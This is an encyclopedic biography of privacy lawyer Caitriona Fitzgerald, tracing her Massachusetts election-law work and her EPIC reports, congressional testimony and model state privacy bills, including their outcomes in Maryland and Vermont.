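# Caitriona Fitzgerald: career and work at the Electronic Privacy Information Center

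## Education, the Massachusetts Legislature and the road to EPIC

Caitriona Fitzgerald is an American lawyer who works on privacy legislation. EPIC's 2026 staff list gives her titles as Deputy Director and Policy Director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy non-profit in Washington, D.C. Before joining the full-time staff in 2015, she earned degrees in computer science and law, clerked at EPIC for part of 2007, and worked for the Massachusetts Legislature, where her last job centered on election law.

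EPIC, founded in 1994, lists policy research, public education, litigation and advocacy among its activities. Its lawyers sue for government records, speak before Congress and file amicus briefs, which are written arguments in cases where EPIC is not a party. According to EPIC's *Press Kit*, the center takes no funding from private companies or government agencies, apart from employers' matching donations and attorneys' fees.

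### Why states write much of US privacy law

Congress has mostly legislated on privacy one sector at a time. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 covers medical records held by doctors and insurers, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 covers websites that collect data from children under 13, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 covers customer information at banks and other financial companies. Shopping apps and fitness trackers often fall outside all three. A comprehensive privacy law would close such gaps by covering personal data across most of the economy. Federal bills to create one, including the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022, have failed. States can pass their own, and California was the first to do so, in 2018. Virginia and Colorado followed in 2021, and more than a dozen other states have since.

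Members of Congress have disagreed most about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A federal statute can set minimum standards and let states adopt stricter rules, as the 1996 health privacy law does, or it can bar states from going further. The 2003 federal law on commercial email displaced a tougher California law that had not yet taken effect. A weak federal privacy law could therefore reduce protections in states that already have strong privacy laws.

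The other long-running dispute is over the private right of action, a provision that lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law. Illinois included one in its 2008 law on fingerprints and other biometric data. Most comprehensive state privacy laws have none and leave enforcement to the attorney general, who has a limited staff and many other duties.

Data minimization means that a company may collect and use only the personal data it needs to provide what the person asked for. A shop that mails a parcel needs the customer's address but not their contact list. Under a weaker law, the shop could collect the contact list too if it disclosed the practice in a privacy policy.

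Fitzgerald had been one of the staff who draft bills for state legislators. Legislators consider bills on every subject, usually with few staff to draft them. Advocates who want the same rules in many states often save them work by writing a model bill, a ready-made text that lawmakers can adopt or adapt.

### Education and the 2007 clerkship

According to her EPIC staff biography, *Caitriona Fitzgerald*, she studied computer science at SUNY Geneseo, a public college in New York State, where she earned a B.A. She also has a J.D. from Northeastern University School of Law in Boston. The biography doesn't give a year for either degree. She is a member of the Massachusetts bar and the bar of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Massachusetts. A speaker profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and a contributor profile from Tech Policy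 Press, both also titled *Caitriona Fitzgerald*, list the same degrees. They add little independent confirmation, because the wording is so close that all three probably come from one text.

Her clerkship is better documented, because it appears in a list of clerks as well as in the biographies. An archived EPIC staff page lists the clerks in the Internet Public Interest Opportunities Program by year, with Fitzgerald under 2007 and Northeastern as her law school. The list has fourteen names for that year, including Jonathan David, also of Northeastern, Harley Geiger of the University of Missouri-Columbia, and four students from the University of Ottawa. Since the list pairs clerks with their schools, she was most likely still a law student, which would put her J.D. in 2007 or later. The 2007 entries do not include months or assignments, so what she worked on is unknown.

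Fitzgerald started her full-time job at EPIC eight years after her clerkship. *Caitriona Fitzgerald*, a profile from the elections resource Election SOS, describes her as "affiliated with EPIC since 2007". That could mean she kept some connection to EPIC throughout, or 2007 could simply be the year of her clerkship. None of the biographies mentions any specific work for EPIC between 2007 and 2015.

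### Jobs in the Massachusetts Legislature

In the intervening years, according to EPIC, Fitzgerald was legal counsel to the Joint Committee on Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy and chief of staff to State Senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat. EPIC describes the Finegold post as her most recent in the Legislature, which implies that the committee job came first. Election SOS adds "General Counsel" to her title in Finegold's office. The other biographies omit this but don't contradict it, since a chief of staff who is a lawyer may well also serve as the office's counsel.

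A joint committee has members from both chambers and examines bills in its field before they go further. This committee's brief is mostly energy. The Massachusetts Legislature's current official description, *Joint Committee on Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy*, lists subjects including energy sources, the siting of energy facilities, public utilities, wind farms and the "bottle bill". No biography mentions any bill that Fitzgerald handled at the committee.

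She may have met Finegold through the committee. According to WHDH's candidate profile, *MA treasurer candidate Barry Finegold Democrat*, Finegold won a state House seat in 1996 and became chairman of the committee in 2009. Environment Massachusetts, an environmental group, later described then-Senator Finegold as the committee's former House chair. But no source shows that Fitzgerald worked for the committee while Finegold chaired it, and she could have worked there before or after.

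The biographies do not date either job, and web searches turn up no dates. State payroll and bar records might provide them. Finegold was still in the House in 2009, and Fitzgerald moved to EPIC in 2015, so she was the senator's chief of staff at some point between those years.

EPIC presents the two jobs as committee work and election-law work. None of the biographies describes either one as privacy or civil liberties advocacy.

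### The election reforms of 2013 and 2014

The main election measure from Finegold's office in this period began as Senate bill 327. Finegold presented it with Sal DiDomenico, Frank Smizik, Jason Lewis and other members, and the Senate referred it to the committee on Election Laws on January 22, 2013, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act reforming election laws* (2013). *Bill Sponsors*, from the legislative tracking service LegiScan, lists 34 sponsors, all Democrats. In September 2013 the bill went forward alongside a new House draft, as is common for Massachusetts bills on overlapping subjects, and it did not pass under its own number.

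The House passed early voting and online registration that year. On January 16, 2014, the Senate approved a longer list of changes by 37 votes to 1, according to *Senate passes Election Modernization Bill*, an article by PIRG, an advocacy group that supported the bill. The Senate's additions included Election Day registration, which lets people register at the polls and vote the same day. The Senate passed its version as an amendment to House bill 3788, and the text is in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment 1* (2014).

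The final bill did not include Election Day registration. IVN's *Massachusetts Lawmakers Overwhelmingly Pass Election Reform Bill* (2014) reported that it passed the House 145–5 and the Senate unanimously. Governor Deval Patrick signed it on May 22, 2014. In WBUR's *Gov. Patrick Signs Early Voting Bill* (2014), Pam Wilmot of Common Cause Massachusetts, one of the groups that had pushed for the changes, said the state could now call itself a national leader on elections. Her description was generous at least on early voting, which 32 states already had.

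The full text of the law, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative to Election Laws*, is specific about how each change was to work.

Starting in 2016, early voting applied to the state elections held every two years in November, but not to primaries. Under the statute, voting opened on the eleventh business day before the election and closed at the end of the second-to-last business day before it, although news reports described a period of eleven days. For the election of November 8, 2016, the period ran from October 24 to November 4. Every city and town had to open at least one early voting site, accessible to people with disabilities, during the clerk's usual business hours, and could add evening and weekend hours. Voters could also vote early by mail, and any written request for a ballot counted as an application if it arrived before noon on the last day of the period.

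The state secretary had to build a secure website for online registration by August 1, 2015. Because people couldn't sign an online form by hand, the Legislature chose to copy the signature that the registry of motor vehicles had on file. A person with no signature there could fill in the form online but had to print it, sign it, and mail or deliver it.

A separate website for checking voter registration was due on the same date. A user enters a name, date of birth and zip code and sees whether a matching voter is on the rolls, whether the registration is active, where to vote, and which officials represent that voter. The site may not display any biographical information beyond what the user typed in.

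From August 1, 2016, people could pre-register to vote at 16. Local registrars list them on the rolls as pre-registrants and remove the label once they reach voting age.

The most technical part of the law is the audit of vote counts after each presidential election, which began with 2016. The procedure runs as follows:

- Within 48 hours of the close of the polls, the state secretary supervises a public random drawing of 3 percent of the state's precincts, rounded up. The drawing may not use a computer.
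- Local officials count the ballots cast in those precincts on election day by hand, in public. They cover the contested races for president, Congress and the state legislature, and one statewide ballot question.
- If the hand count differs from the original tally, the hand count becomes the official result for that precinct.
- If the difference casts reasonable doubt on the outcome, or points to a systemic failure in the counting, the secretary may order audits of further precincts.

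The law also made smaller administrative changes. It required local election officials to attend free annual training and let voters registered under a political designation that did not qualify as a party choose any party's ballot in a primary. According to State Representative Paul Donato in Inside Medford's *Legislature Sends Election Laws Bill to Governor* (2014), it also ended a requirement, which no other state had, that voting machines have a device to cancel ballots.

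A task force was to study same-day registration, the costs of early voting, long lines at polling places and online voting. Its report was due by August 1, 2017.

Voters first used early voting in a state election in the fall of 2016 (Jongbloed, *Early Voting*, 2016). A 2022 law replaced parts of the 2014 scheme with broader rules (GBH, *Mail in voting is permanent in Massachusetts*, 2022). It allows all voters to vote by mail in presidential, state and municipal elections, and extends early in-person voting to primaries. It also moved the registration deadline from 20 days before an election to 10, but did not introduce same-day registration.

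### What the record shows of her part

When the 2014 law passed, House Speaker Robert DeLeo thanked "Chairman Finegold" in a statement that Inside Medford carried. *Barry Finegold*, a profile from NewDEAL Leaders, a network of elected officials, credits his leadership for the Senate bill. DiDomenico recalls in *Electoral Reform* that he also helped craft the law as vice chair of the Joint Committee on Election Laws.

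The only evidence connecting Fitzgerald with the 2014 law is EPIC's statement that, as Finegold's chief of staff, she "focused on election law reforms". EPIC does not name the law, but no other election measure from Finegold's office fits the description nearly as well. If she was already chief of staff in 2013 and 2014, which is likely although her time in the job is undated, she probably worked on the bill. Legislative staff are seldom named on the bills they draft, and the text of this law names neither staff nor sponsors. No source connects her with any particular section, though her computing degree might suggest an interest in the audits or the registration website.

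At EPIC, she later worked on one item from the task force's list, co-writing *The Secret Ballot at Risk*, a report on the threat that internet voting poses to voter privacy.

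## Positions at EPIC from 2015 to 2021

Fitzgerald joined EPIC's full-time staff in 2015, initially worked on state legislation, and was Deputy Director by August 2021. Web searches found no announcements of her appointments, so each date below is one on which she or EPIC used the title. She may have already held it for months.

- State Policy Coordinator: August 18, 2016, in the author notes of *The Secret Ballot at Risk*.
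- Policy Director: November 28, 2017, in a letter to members of Congress that appears in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Algorithms* (2018), the printed record of a hearing.
- Interim Associate Director and Policy Director: September 22, 2020, in EPIC's *The Need for Federal Data Privacy Legislation* (2020), a letter to a Senate committee, and again on January 20, 2021, in a letter from EPIC (2021) to a committee of the Washington State Senate.
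- Deputy Director: August 14, 2021, on the EPIC home page.

Fitzgerald and Marc Rotenberg, then EPIC's president, sent the 2017 letter. On April 21, 2020, EPIC (2020) announced that Rotenberg was leaving and that Alan Butler, its general counsel, would be interim executive director while the board searched for a successor. The announcement does not mention Fitzgerald. But she was Policy Director in September 2019, and when she signed the Senate letter with Butler a year later, she had an interim title as well. She most likely took on the interim role because Rotenberg left. An undated Election SOS profile lists both titles, so it probably dates from this period.

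The board made Butler's appointment permanent after a six-month search. Soon afterwards, he mentioned in an interview with IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that Virginia had just passed its privacy law, which dates the interview to early 2021. Fitzgerald was still using the interim title on January 20 of that year, so she became Deputy Director within the following seven months. She continued to lead EPIC's policy work, according to an archived EPIC staff page from about the same time. She also managed EPIC's website, according to the earlier profile and a later one from Election SOS.

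### The State Policy Project

In May 2015 EPIC launched the State Policy Project to track privacy and civil liberties bills across the country and to identify new developments and model legislation. It chose eight subjects:

- student privacy
- drones
- consumer data security
- data breach notification, meaning the duty to tell people when someone has stolen their data
- location privacy
- genetic privacy
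- the right to be forgotten, which lets people have some old information about themselves removed from search results
- auto black boxes, the recorders in cars that store data such as speed and braking before a crash

EPIC appears to have hired Fitzgerald for the project. She arrived the year it launched, her first known title was State Policy Coordinator, and she had spent years on the staff of a state legislature. However, no source confirms that she was hired for it, and the launch notice does not list any staff.

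According to EPIC's news log, in August 2016 EPIC urged the Wisconsin legislature to protect student privacy, and in October it prepared to testify in Maryland on cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone tower to locate or intercept phones. The headlines don't show which staff members did this work. The project was still tracking state genetic privacy laws in October 2021.

### *The Secret Ballot at Risk*

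Fitzgerald's first major report at EPIC, *The Secret Ballot at Risk*, was about voting. She wrote it with Pamela Smith, president of the Verified Voting Foundation, which works on the security of voting systems, and Susannah Goodman, who ran Common Cause's national Voting Integrity Campaign. Rotenberg reviewed the text. The report states in its author notes that Fitzgerald, as Finegold's chief of staff, was "heavily involved in the drafting and passage" of the 2014 Massachusetts election law. This confirms her work on the law, since her current EPIC biography only implies that she worked on it.

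The report is about what happens when a voter returns a marked ballot online. A postal voter typically puts the ballot in a plain inner sleeve and signs the outer envelope. Officials check the signature, then separate the ballot from the envelope before they count it. A ballot sent by email, online fax or web portal has no such layers. Officials must know who sent it to check that the sender was entitled to vote, and a clerk who opens the message can see both the voter's identity and their choices.

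An intruder may also be able to see both and change the votes without the voter knowing. Fitzgerald and colleagues cited researchers who found they could intercept and alter votes in an online system in New South Wales, Australia. Voters there had cast over 66,000 votes before officials fixed the flaw.

In 2016, 32 states and the District of Columbia accepted ballots online from at least some voters. Most allowed this only for military and overseas voters. Utah also allowed it for voters with disabilities, and Alaska for anyone voting absentee.

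The authors reported that 28 of these states and D.C. required online voters to waive their right to a secret ballot, and Common Cause's press release *New Report* gave the same figure. But the report's lists name only 27 states: 14 that required the waiver by statute, 5 by regulation, and 8 on the instructions of election officials. The authors describe the regulation group as six states and D.C. but name only five states, so they probably counted D.C. twice. Of the other five states, four gave no warning about secrecy. The fifth, Montana, required by law that online votes remain secret, which the authors considered technically impossible.

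Forty-four state constitutions guarantee secrecy in voting, and the remaining states protect it by statute. "The Secret Ballot at Risk" defends this secrecy mainly as a protection against coercion. It cites a Civil War case in which Secretary of War Edwin Stanton dismissed 20 clerks who had endorsed Lincoln's opponent. Its modern examples include Georgia-Pacific, whose executives told workers that they might "suffer the consequences" if the company's favored candidates lost. That is evidence that employers still pressure staff, although no employer in the modern examples saw a ballot.

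Smith pointed out that voters could protect themselves without any change in the law. The authors advised them to:

- ask for an absentee ballot early, since officials must send requested ballots to military and overseas voters at least 45 days before a federal election
- receive the blank ballot electronically if the post is slow, which reveals nothing about how they will vote
- print the ballot before marking it, or mark it on a device that is offline and then print it
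- return the paper by post or a trackable express service, never by email, online fax or web portal

There is a serious case for returning ballots online. Some overseas voters have no reliable mail, and a ballot that arrives too late doesn't count. In *Bridgeman v. McPherson*, voters challenged California's rule that anyone returning a ballot by fax must waive secrecy. The state's Court of Appeal upheld the rule, holding that judges had to balance the right to a secret ballot against the right to vote at all. It accepted the Legislature's view that overseas voters needed the fax option. Paper ballots can also compromise the privacy of voters with disabilities, because someone who cannot see or handle the paper may need a helper, who then knows their vote.

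Fitzgerald and her co-authors acknowledged that voting by traditional methods was hard for some people overseas. They responded to *Bridgeman* by arguing that the court had considered only faxes over ordinary telephone lines, which expose a ballot to people in the election office, whereas a hacker could expose or alter votes in bulk. They also cited a federal court in Pennsylvania that in 2004 refused to let voters return ballots by fax or email, partly because they would lose the secrecy of their vote. For military voters overseas, they pointed to free express mail, which took an average of 5.2 days to reach election offices. For voters with disabilities, they recommended accessible software that marks a ballot without sending the choices over the internet.

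These solutions work best for the military. Civilians abroad do not get the free express service, and accessible software still produces a printed ballot that someone has to put in an envelope.

CTVotersCount's *Secret Ballot At Risk*, a post on a Connecticut election-integrity site, recommended the report but criticized two omissions. One was the "ballot selfie", a voter's photograph of a marked ballot, which can prove to a vote buyer or an employer how the person voted. EPIC took up that subject in March 2017, when Colorado's governor was considering a bill on it. The other was the risk of absentee voting in general, which is the more awkward omission for the report. Its advice protects a ballot from hackers and clerks, but a relative or employer can still watch someone fill in a postal ballot at home.

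### *Grading on a Curve*

By 2019 Fitzgerald was also working on federal bills. On September 9 of that year EPIC (2019) released *Grading on a Curve*, which scored the privacy bills then before Congress on a 100-point scale. EPIC issued it under its own name, but the archived staff page lists Fitzgerald as the author. Updated editions followed in November 2019 and April 2020.

The November 2019 edition of EPIC's *Grading on a Curve* uses ten grading criteria. Five are worth 15 points each: leaving room for stronger state laws, creating a data protection agency, enforcement, individual rights to see, correct and delete data, and duties on the companies that hold it. Data minimization and privacy-protective design form a single criterion worth 7 points. The definition of personal data, transparency about algorithms, and limits on government access are worth 5 points each, and a ban on "take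 it or leave it" terms is worth 3.

These were the results in November 2019:

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Privacy Act | Eshoo, Lofgren | 80 | A |
| Mind Your Own Business Act | Wyden | 53 | A- |
| Privacy Bill of Rights Act | Markey | 48 | A- |
| DATA Privacy Act | Cortez Masto | 37 | B+ |
| American Data Dissemination Act | Rubio | 27 | B |
| Social Media Protection and Consumer Rights Act | Klobuchar, Kennedy | 19 | B- |
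| Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act | DelBene | 10 | C |
| BROWSER Act | Blackburn | -4 | F |

The title refers to the gap between scores and grades. Senator Ed Markey's bill ranked first in September with only 48 points, and Fitzgerald said that even if it passed, US privacy protection might not be sufficient for the digital economy. Rubio's bill left the details to later rules, so its score of 27 depended on EPIC's assumption that those rules would follow the Privacy Act of 1974.

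Preemption had the largest effect on the scores. A bill earned 15 points for protecting stronger state laws and 5 for not mentioning them, and lost 10 for overriding them. DelBene's bill, which scored 10, would have scored 35 if it had protected state laws instead. Someone who thinks companies need a single national rule would count preemption as a merit, so the ranking is only as persuasive as EPIC's view of state law. The Online Privacy Act's first place is more secure. It was the only bill in the table that created a data protection agency, which earned it 15 points, but it would still have led with 65 points without them.

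Fitzgerald also complained in September that Congress had held no hearings on the bills and that they seemed stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee. On November 21, 2019, she was EPIC's press contact for the Center for Digital Democracy's *Grading Digital Privacy Proposals in Congress*, a note to reporters from ten consumer, privacy and civil rights groups. The other contacts included Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America and Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy.

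New proposals soon made the November table incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's *Watching the Watchers* counted four new consumer privacy bills and two discussion drafts within a few months. EPIC's *Privacy Legislation Report Card* (2020), the summary of the April edition, added Senator Maria Cantwell's bill with an A-, Jerry Moran's with a B and Roger Wicker's with a B-. The eight earlier grades stayed the same. None of the eleven proposals limited government access to personal data.

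### A new agency or a stronger Federal Trade Commission

A data protection agency is a regulator whose main job is to write and enforce rules on personal data. According to EPIC, almost every democracy except the United States has one. Most of this work in the U.S. falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also polices competition and consumer fraud.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Data Protection Act, a bill to create a data protection agency, on February 13, 2020. Fitzgerald and Ari Waldman, a professor on EPIC's advisory board, stood with her at the launch. EPIC's home page later called Fitzgerald "Deputy Director" in its account of the event, but that was her title in 2021, not at the time of the launch. The April report card praised the bill but did not grade it. Congress did not pass the bill, and Gillibrand reintroduced it on June 17, 2021.

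Butler and Fitzgerald made their fullest case for an agency in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 22, 2020. Their main evidence was the FTC's use of consent orders, settlements in which a company promises to change its conduct and can be fined only if it breaks the promise. The FTC reached one with Facebook in 2011, after complaints by EPIC and others. According to the letter, the FTC brought no enforcement action under the order before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on 87 million users. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about 7 percent of the company's projected advertising revenue that year. Butler and Fitzgerald objected that the settlement left Facebook's data collection largely unchanged, and they quoted FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, who had dissented for the same reason.

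The argument for strengthening the FTC rather than creating a new agency is that it already has investigators, lawyers and experience, and that many of its failures came from weak legal powers. FTC chairman Joseph Simons told Congress in November 2019 that "we've done as much as we can do with the tools we have". Several bills before the committee would have given the FTC more authority, which Congress could do faster than setting up a new agency.

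Butler and Fitzgerald replied in their letter that the FTC had not used its existing powers. It could already write rules on unfair practices, data from smart electricity meters and data collection by car dealers, and then fine companies for a first offense. EPIC later published a separate report on these unused powers. The examples are good evidence that Simons overstated his difficulty, but weaker evidence that a new agency was needed. Its leaders could be just as cautious, although they would have no competition cases to put first. Butler and Fitzgerald also blamed the lack of such an agency for high levels of data breach and identity theft in the United States, but gave no figures from other countries for comparison.

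The 2020 letter said that the FTC's problems were "not lack of budget or staff". On September 14, 2021, EPIC strongly supported a House committee's vote to give the FTC $1 billion for a new privacy bureau. Fitzgerald, by then Deputy Director, called the money "a step in the right direction". She asked the FTC to use the money to start writing privacy rules promptly, and she asked Congress to follow the funding with a comprehensive privacy law and a separate agency.

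## The 2022 testimony to Congress and the model state privacy bill

On June 14, 2022, Fitzgerald testified to a House subcommittee in favor of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan federal privacy bill unveiled that month. After Congress failed to pass the bill, EPIC turned it into a model bill for the states. In 2024 Fitzgerald and three co-authors drafted a second model, which starts from a weaker law already in force in Connecticut.

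### Testimony on the federal bill

Earlier federal privacy bills had stalled over preemption and the private right of action. The ADPPA offered a compromise on both, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) noted. It would have preempted many state laws but preserved some, and would have let individuals sue in some cases.

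Fitzgerald mainly criticized "notice and choice", the approach in which a company describes its data practices in a privacy policy and leaves customers to object. In her written testimony, *Statement of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2022), she cited Flo Health, the maker of a fertility-tracking app. The FTC alleged that Flo had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and others after promising to keep it private, and the company settled. Fitzgerald said that the FTC had a case only because Flo had broken its promise, and that no federal law would have expressly prohibited the sharing if Flo had disclosed it in its privacy policy.

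Section 101 of the ADPPA would have allowed companies to collect, use and transfer only data that was reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the person had requested, or to send a message the person would expect, with some listed exceptions. Companies would also have needed express consent for sensitive data. The bill would have banned most transfers of precise location data, biometric data, genetic data and Social Security numbers.

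Fitzgerald supported these rules and the bill's civil rights provisions. She cited reporting by The Markup, a news site, that universities had used college-application software to aim enrollment ads only at white students. She also welcomed the private right of action and a new power for the FTC to fine companies for a first violation. EPIC still wanted a separate data protection agency, but she accepted the bill's proposed FTC bureau as a step in that direction, provided Congress funded it properly.

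She asked for several changes:

- statutory damages, which are fixed sums that a court can award without proof of financial loss
- a duty of loyalty, which would make companies act in the best interest of the people whose data they collect
- fuller impact assessments of algorithms, covering how a company developed each one, its training data and its intended purpose
- wider power for the FTC to write rules, including on data minimization and preemption
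- enforcement by specialized state privacy agencies as well as by attorneys general

Statutory damages were the most important request for making the right to sue effective. Someone whose fertility data reaches an advertiser may have lost no money, so a right to recover only actual losses could be worth very little.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee introduced the bill as H.R. 8152 on June 21. The next day Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said it had "major enforcement holes", according to Orrick's *House Subcommittee Hears Testimony On Privacy Bill* (2022). EPIC (2022) supported an amended version in a letter of July 19. The House committee approved the bill 53 to 2, but Congress did not enact it.

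### Two model bills

In an article the following year, Fitzgerald urged state legislators to reuse the ADPPA's text because both parties, industry, and civil rights and consumer groups had already negotiated over it. EPIC had adapted it into a model bill, the State Data Privacy and Protection Act. No source identifies who drafted it. In 2023, EPIC told a Maryland legislative committee that the bill before it, HB 807, was a good start but that the ADPPA was a stronger model. Fitzgerald said in an interview, summarized in EPIC's *Law360* (2024), that legislatures in Maryland, Maine and Vermont were considering similar bills by March 2024.

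Many lawmakers, however, told EPIC that they would rather strengthen an existing state law than adopt a new framework, according to EPIC's *The State Data Privacy Act*. On September 24, 2024, EPIC and Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, released a second model bill, the State Data Privacy Act. Its main drafters were Fitzgerald and Kara Williams of EPIC, Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports, and Maggie Oates, a consultant to Consumer Reports. Fitzgerald, Oates and colleagues (2024) explained in *The State Data Privacy Act* that they wrote the bill by marking up the Connecticut Data Privacy Act. They considered the Connecticut law full of loopholes, but legislators knew it and industry often recommended it.

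Fitzgerald and Schwartz (2025) presented the bill in *A New Model for State Privacy Legislation*, published in Tech Policy Press on January 6. That April, EPIC and Consumer Reports reissued it with a revised test for when a company must treat a user as a minor, according to EPIC. The bill's endorsers include the Center for Democracy & Technology, Common Sense Media and the Consumer Federation of America.

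Both models limit data collection much as the ADPPA would have. Under the second, a business may collect ordinary personal data only if it is "reasonably necessary" for the requested service. It may collect sensitive data only if strictly necessary, and may not sell that data or use it for targeted advertising. Sensitive data includes health and biometric data, precise location, anything about a person under 18, and a record of someone's activity across different companies' websites, according to the section-by-section summary by EPIC and Consumer Reports (2024).

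The drafters used that last category to deal with advertising, which many businesses feared a minimization rule would end. A football team can still advertise on a sports app, because the ad is matched to the page's subject rather than to the reader. A shop can use its own sales records to advertise to its customers. It can also advertise sneakers elsewhere to someone who looked at them on its website, unless that person has opted out. But an advertising company may not follow people from site to site to build profiles of them.

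The model bill bans discriminatory uses of data, according to EPIC (2024). The version of Vermont's bill S.71 that Fitzgerald supported in March 2025 includes such a ban. In her testimony for EPIC (2025), she said it would prohibit using data to discriminate by race, color, national origin, religion, disability, gender, sex or sexual orientation, including by denying some people equal access to what a business offers. For example, a retailer that used browsing data to hide an offer from members of one religion would break the privacy law, even if no older discrimination law covered online shops.

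The model bill let individuals sue violators other than small businesses. The drafters reasoned that small firms often collect less data and have fewer resources to comply with the law. Fitzgerald and Schwartz argued that attorneys general could not enforce the law alone. They noted that there had been only a handful of public enforcement actions under state privacy laws, despite what they called clear evidence of widespread non-compliance.

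The drafters made another concession on institutions that federal privacy laws already cover. Connecticut exempted these institutions entirely, whereas the model bill exempts only the data that federal law protects. A hospital's medical records would therefore stay under federal rules, while the state law would cover data about visitors to the hospital's website. The drafters acknowledged that the bill was not their ideal.

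### Example: a recipe app that wants location data

Suppose a free recipe app asks for a phone's precise location so that the app's owner can sell the data to a broker. The app works just as well without the location.

Under a notice-and-opt-out law, the owner of a recipe app can write in the privacy policy that the app collects location "for marketing and sharing with partners". The law requires the data to be necessary for the purposes the company has disclosed, and marketing is one of them, so the collection is allowed. Users can opt out of the sale of their location data if they find the right setting. Connecticut and the states that copied its law also require consent, because they treat precise location as sensitive data. The owner can usually get that consent with a pop-up that users tap through to use the app.

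Under the model bill, the owner of a recipe app may not collect a user's precise location, even from a user who would have tapped "allow", because showing recipes does not strictly require it. Selling the location would be a second violation. The attorney general could act against the owner. Users could also sue, unless the owner qualified as a small business. Many recipe app owners probably would, so the exemption would often prevent private suits in cases like this.

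Fitzgerald gives the example of a map app. The app needs the phone's location to give directions and may collect it for that purpose, but it does not need to sell the data.

The rule is harder to apply when a company adds features. If the recipe app offered to find the nearest shop that stocks saffron, it would need some location data. Regulators and courts would have to decide how precise the location must be and how long the app may keep it. A company could also add a feature mainly to justify collecting the data.

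### Maryland and Maine

Maryland enacted the law closest to EPIC's proposals on data collection. Its Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect on October 1, 2025, limits collection by default, bans the sale of sensitive data and prohibits targeted advertising to children and teenagers. The act does not itself create a private right of action. Fitzgerald and Schwartz credited Sara Love, then a member of the House of Delegates, with championing the bill.

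EPIC had lobbied in Maryland for the ADPPA's rules, but no source shows that legislators there worked from EPIC's model text. The second model, which EPIC and Consumer Reports released months after Maryland passed its law, follows that law in banning the sale of sensitive data.

In Maine, a strong privacy bill fell a few votes short on the last day of the 2024 session. The state still had no comprehensive privacy law by mid-June 2026. LaCasse's *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law* lists Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont as the states that had passed such laws in 2026. Maine's regular session ends in the spring in even-numbered years, so passing a law later in 2026 would have needed a special session.

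### Vermont

Vermont came close to adopting the whole package in 2024. Its legislature passed H.121, which had Maryland-style data minimization, a ban on selling sensitive data and a limited private right of action. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, and the legislature failed to override the veto. Scott was the first governor to veto a comprehensive consumer privacy bill, according to *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

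Supporters tried again in 2025 with S.71. Fitzgerald testified for it on March 11, and a Consumer Reports official did the next day. Privacy Daily's *Consumer Groups Urges Vermont to Pass Stronger Privacy Bill Than Other States* (2025) reported that the Vermont Chamber of Commerce backed a rival bill, S.93.

By April 2026 the sponsors had removed the private right of action from S.71. Fitzgerald (2026) still supported that draft in testimony to a House committee because it kept the minimization rule and the ban on selling sensitive data. She called the removal "a massive concession" and hoped the legislature would reconsider it once the law was in force. She added that the attorney general's office had said it lacked the resources to enforce the law adequately.

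Despite the concession, VTDigger's *Lawmakers race to finish data privacy bill* (2026) reported an outcry from businesses and medical providers within days. By late May the bill had lost both provisions that had kept Fitzgerald's support. On May 28 EPIC and Consumer Reports urged senators to vote no. In the letter, which EPIC (2026) quotes, Fitzgerald wrote that passing the bill was "worse than passing nothing at all" because it would give Vermonters the illusion of privacy.

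The House disagreed and passed the bill 129 to 3. Representative Mike Marcotte, who chaired the committee that heard Fitzgerald in April, said in VermontBiz's *Legislature passes data privacy bill, S.71* that the bill gave businesses a "New England framework". Scott signed it on June 16, 2026, and it is now Act 145, according to the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026). The same page lists Fitzgerald and Schwartz among the witnesses in both chambers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2028.

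Little of what distinguished the model from Connecticut's law survived:

| Subject | Model bill | Vermont's Act 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal data | Only what the requested service reasonably needs | What the company's disclosed purposes reasonably need |
| Selling sensitive data | Not allowed | Allowed with consent |
| Targeted ads to minors | Not allowed under 18 | Not allowed from 13 to 17, if the company knows the age |
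| Discrimination | A ban on discriminatory uses of data | A ban on uses that break existing discrimination laws |
| Institutions under federal privacy laws | Exempts only the data those laws cover | Exempts many banks and health providers entirely |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Yes, except against small businesses | No |

The model bill was written as amendments to Connecticut's law, which may have made this retreat easier because legislators could restore the original law by deleting the amendments. In a Consumer Reports statement, Schwartz said the outcome was industry's favored model "with no compromises on any of the key issues".

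Even so, the law's direct effects are hard to call "worse than passing nothing." Vermonters gain rights to see, correct and delete their data, to opt out of its sale, and to learn which third parties bought it. The Future of Privacy Forum ranks the law among the broadest in the country. EPIC also objected that the bill undermined Vermont's existing code for children's online services, but under the enacted text, the more protective law prevails where the two conflict.

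Fitzgerald's claim is stronger if read as a prediction that a weak law will block a better one. Connecticut counts against that prediction, since its legislature amended its law in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Schwartz hoped for quick improvements of that kind. The Vermont legislature also declared that it would consider a private right of action if the attorney general did not receive enough money to enforce the law, which is close to what Fitzgerald had requested in April.

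### Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, Fitzgerald's home state for much of her career, the Senate passed a comprehensive privacy bill 40–0 in September 2025 and the House passed its own version 146–0 on June 4, 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts data privacy act* (2025). The Senate rejected the House's version, and a six-member conference committee took over writing a single text. Barry Finegold, Fitzgerald's former employer, is one of the committee's three senators. No source indicates whether she worked with him on the bill.

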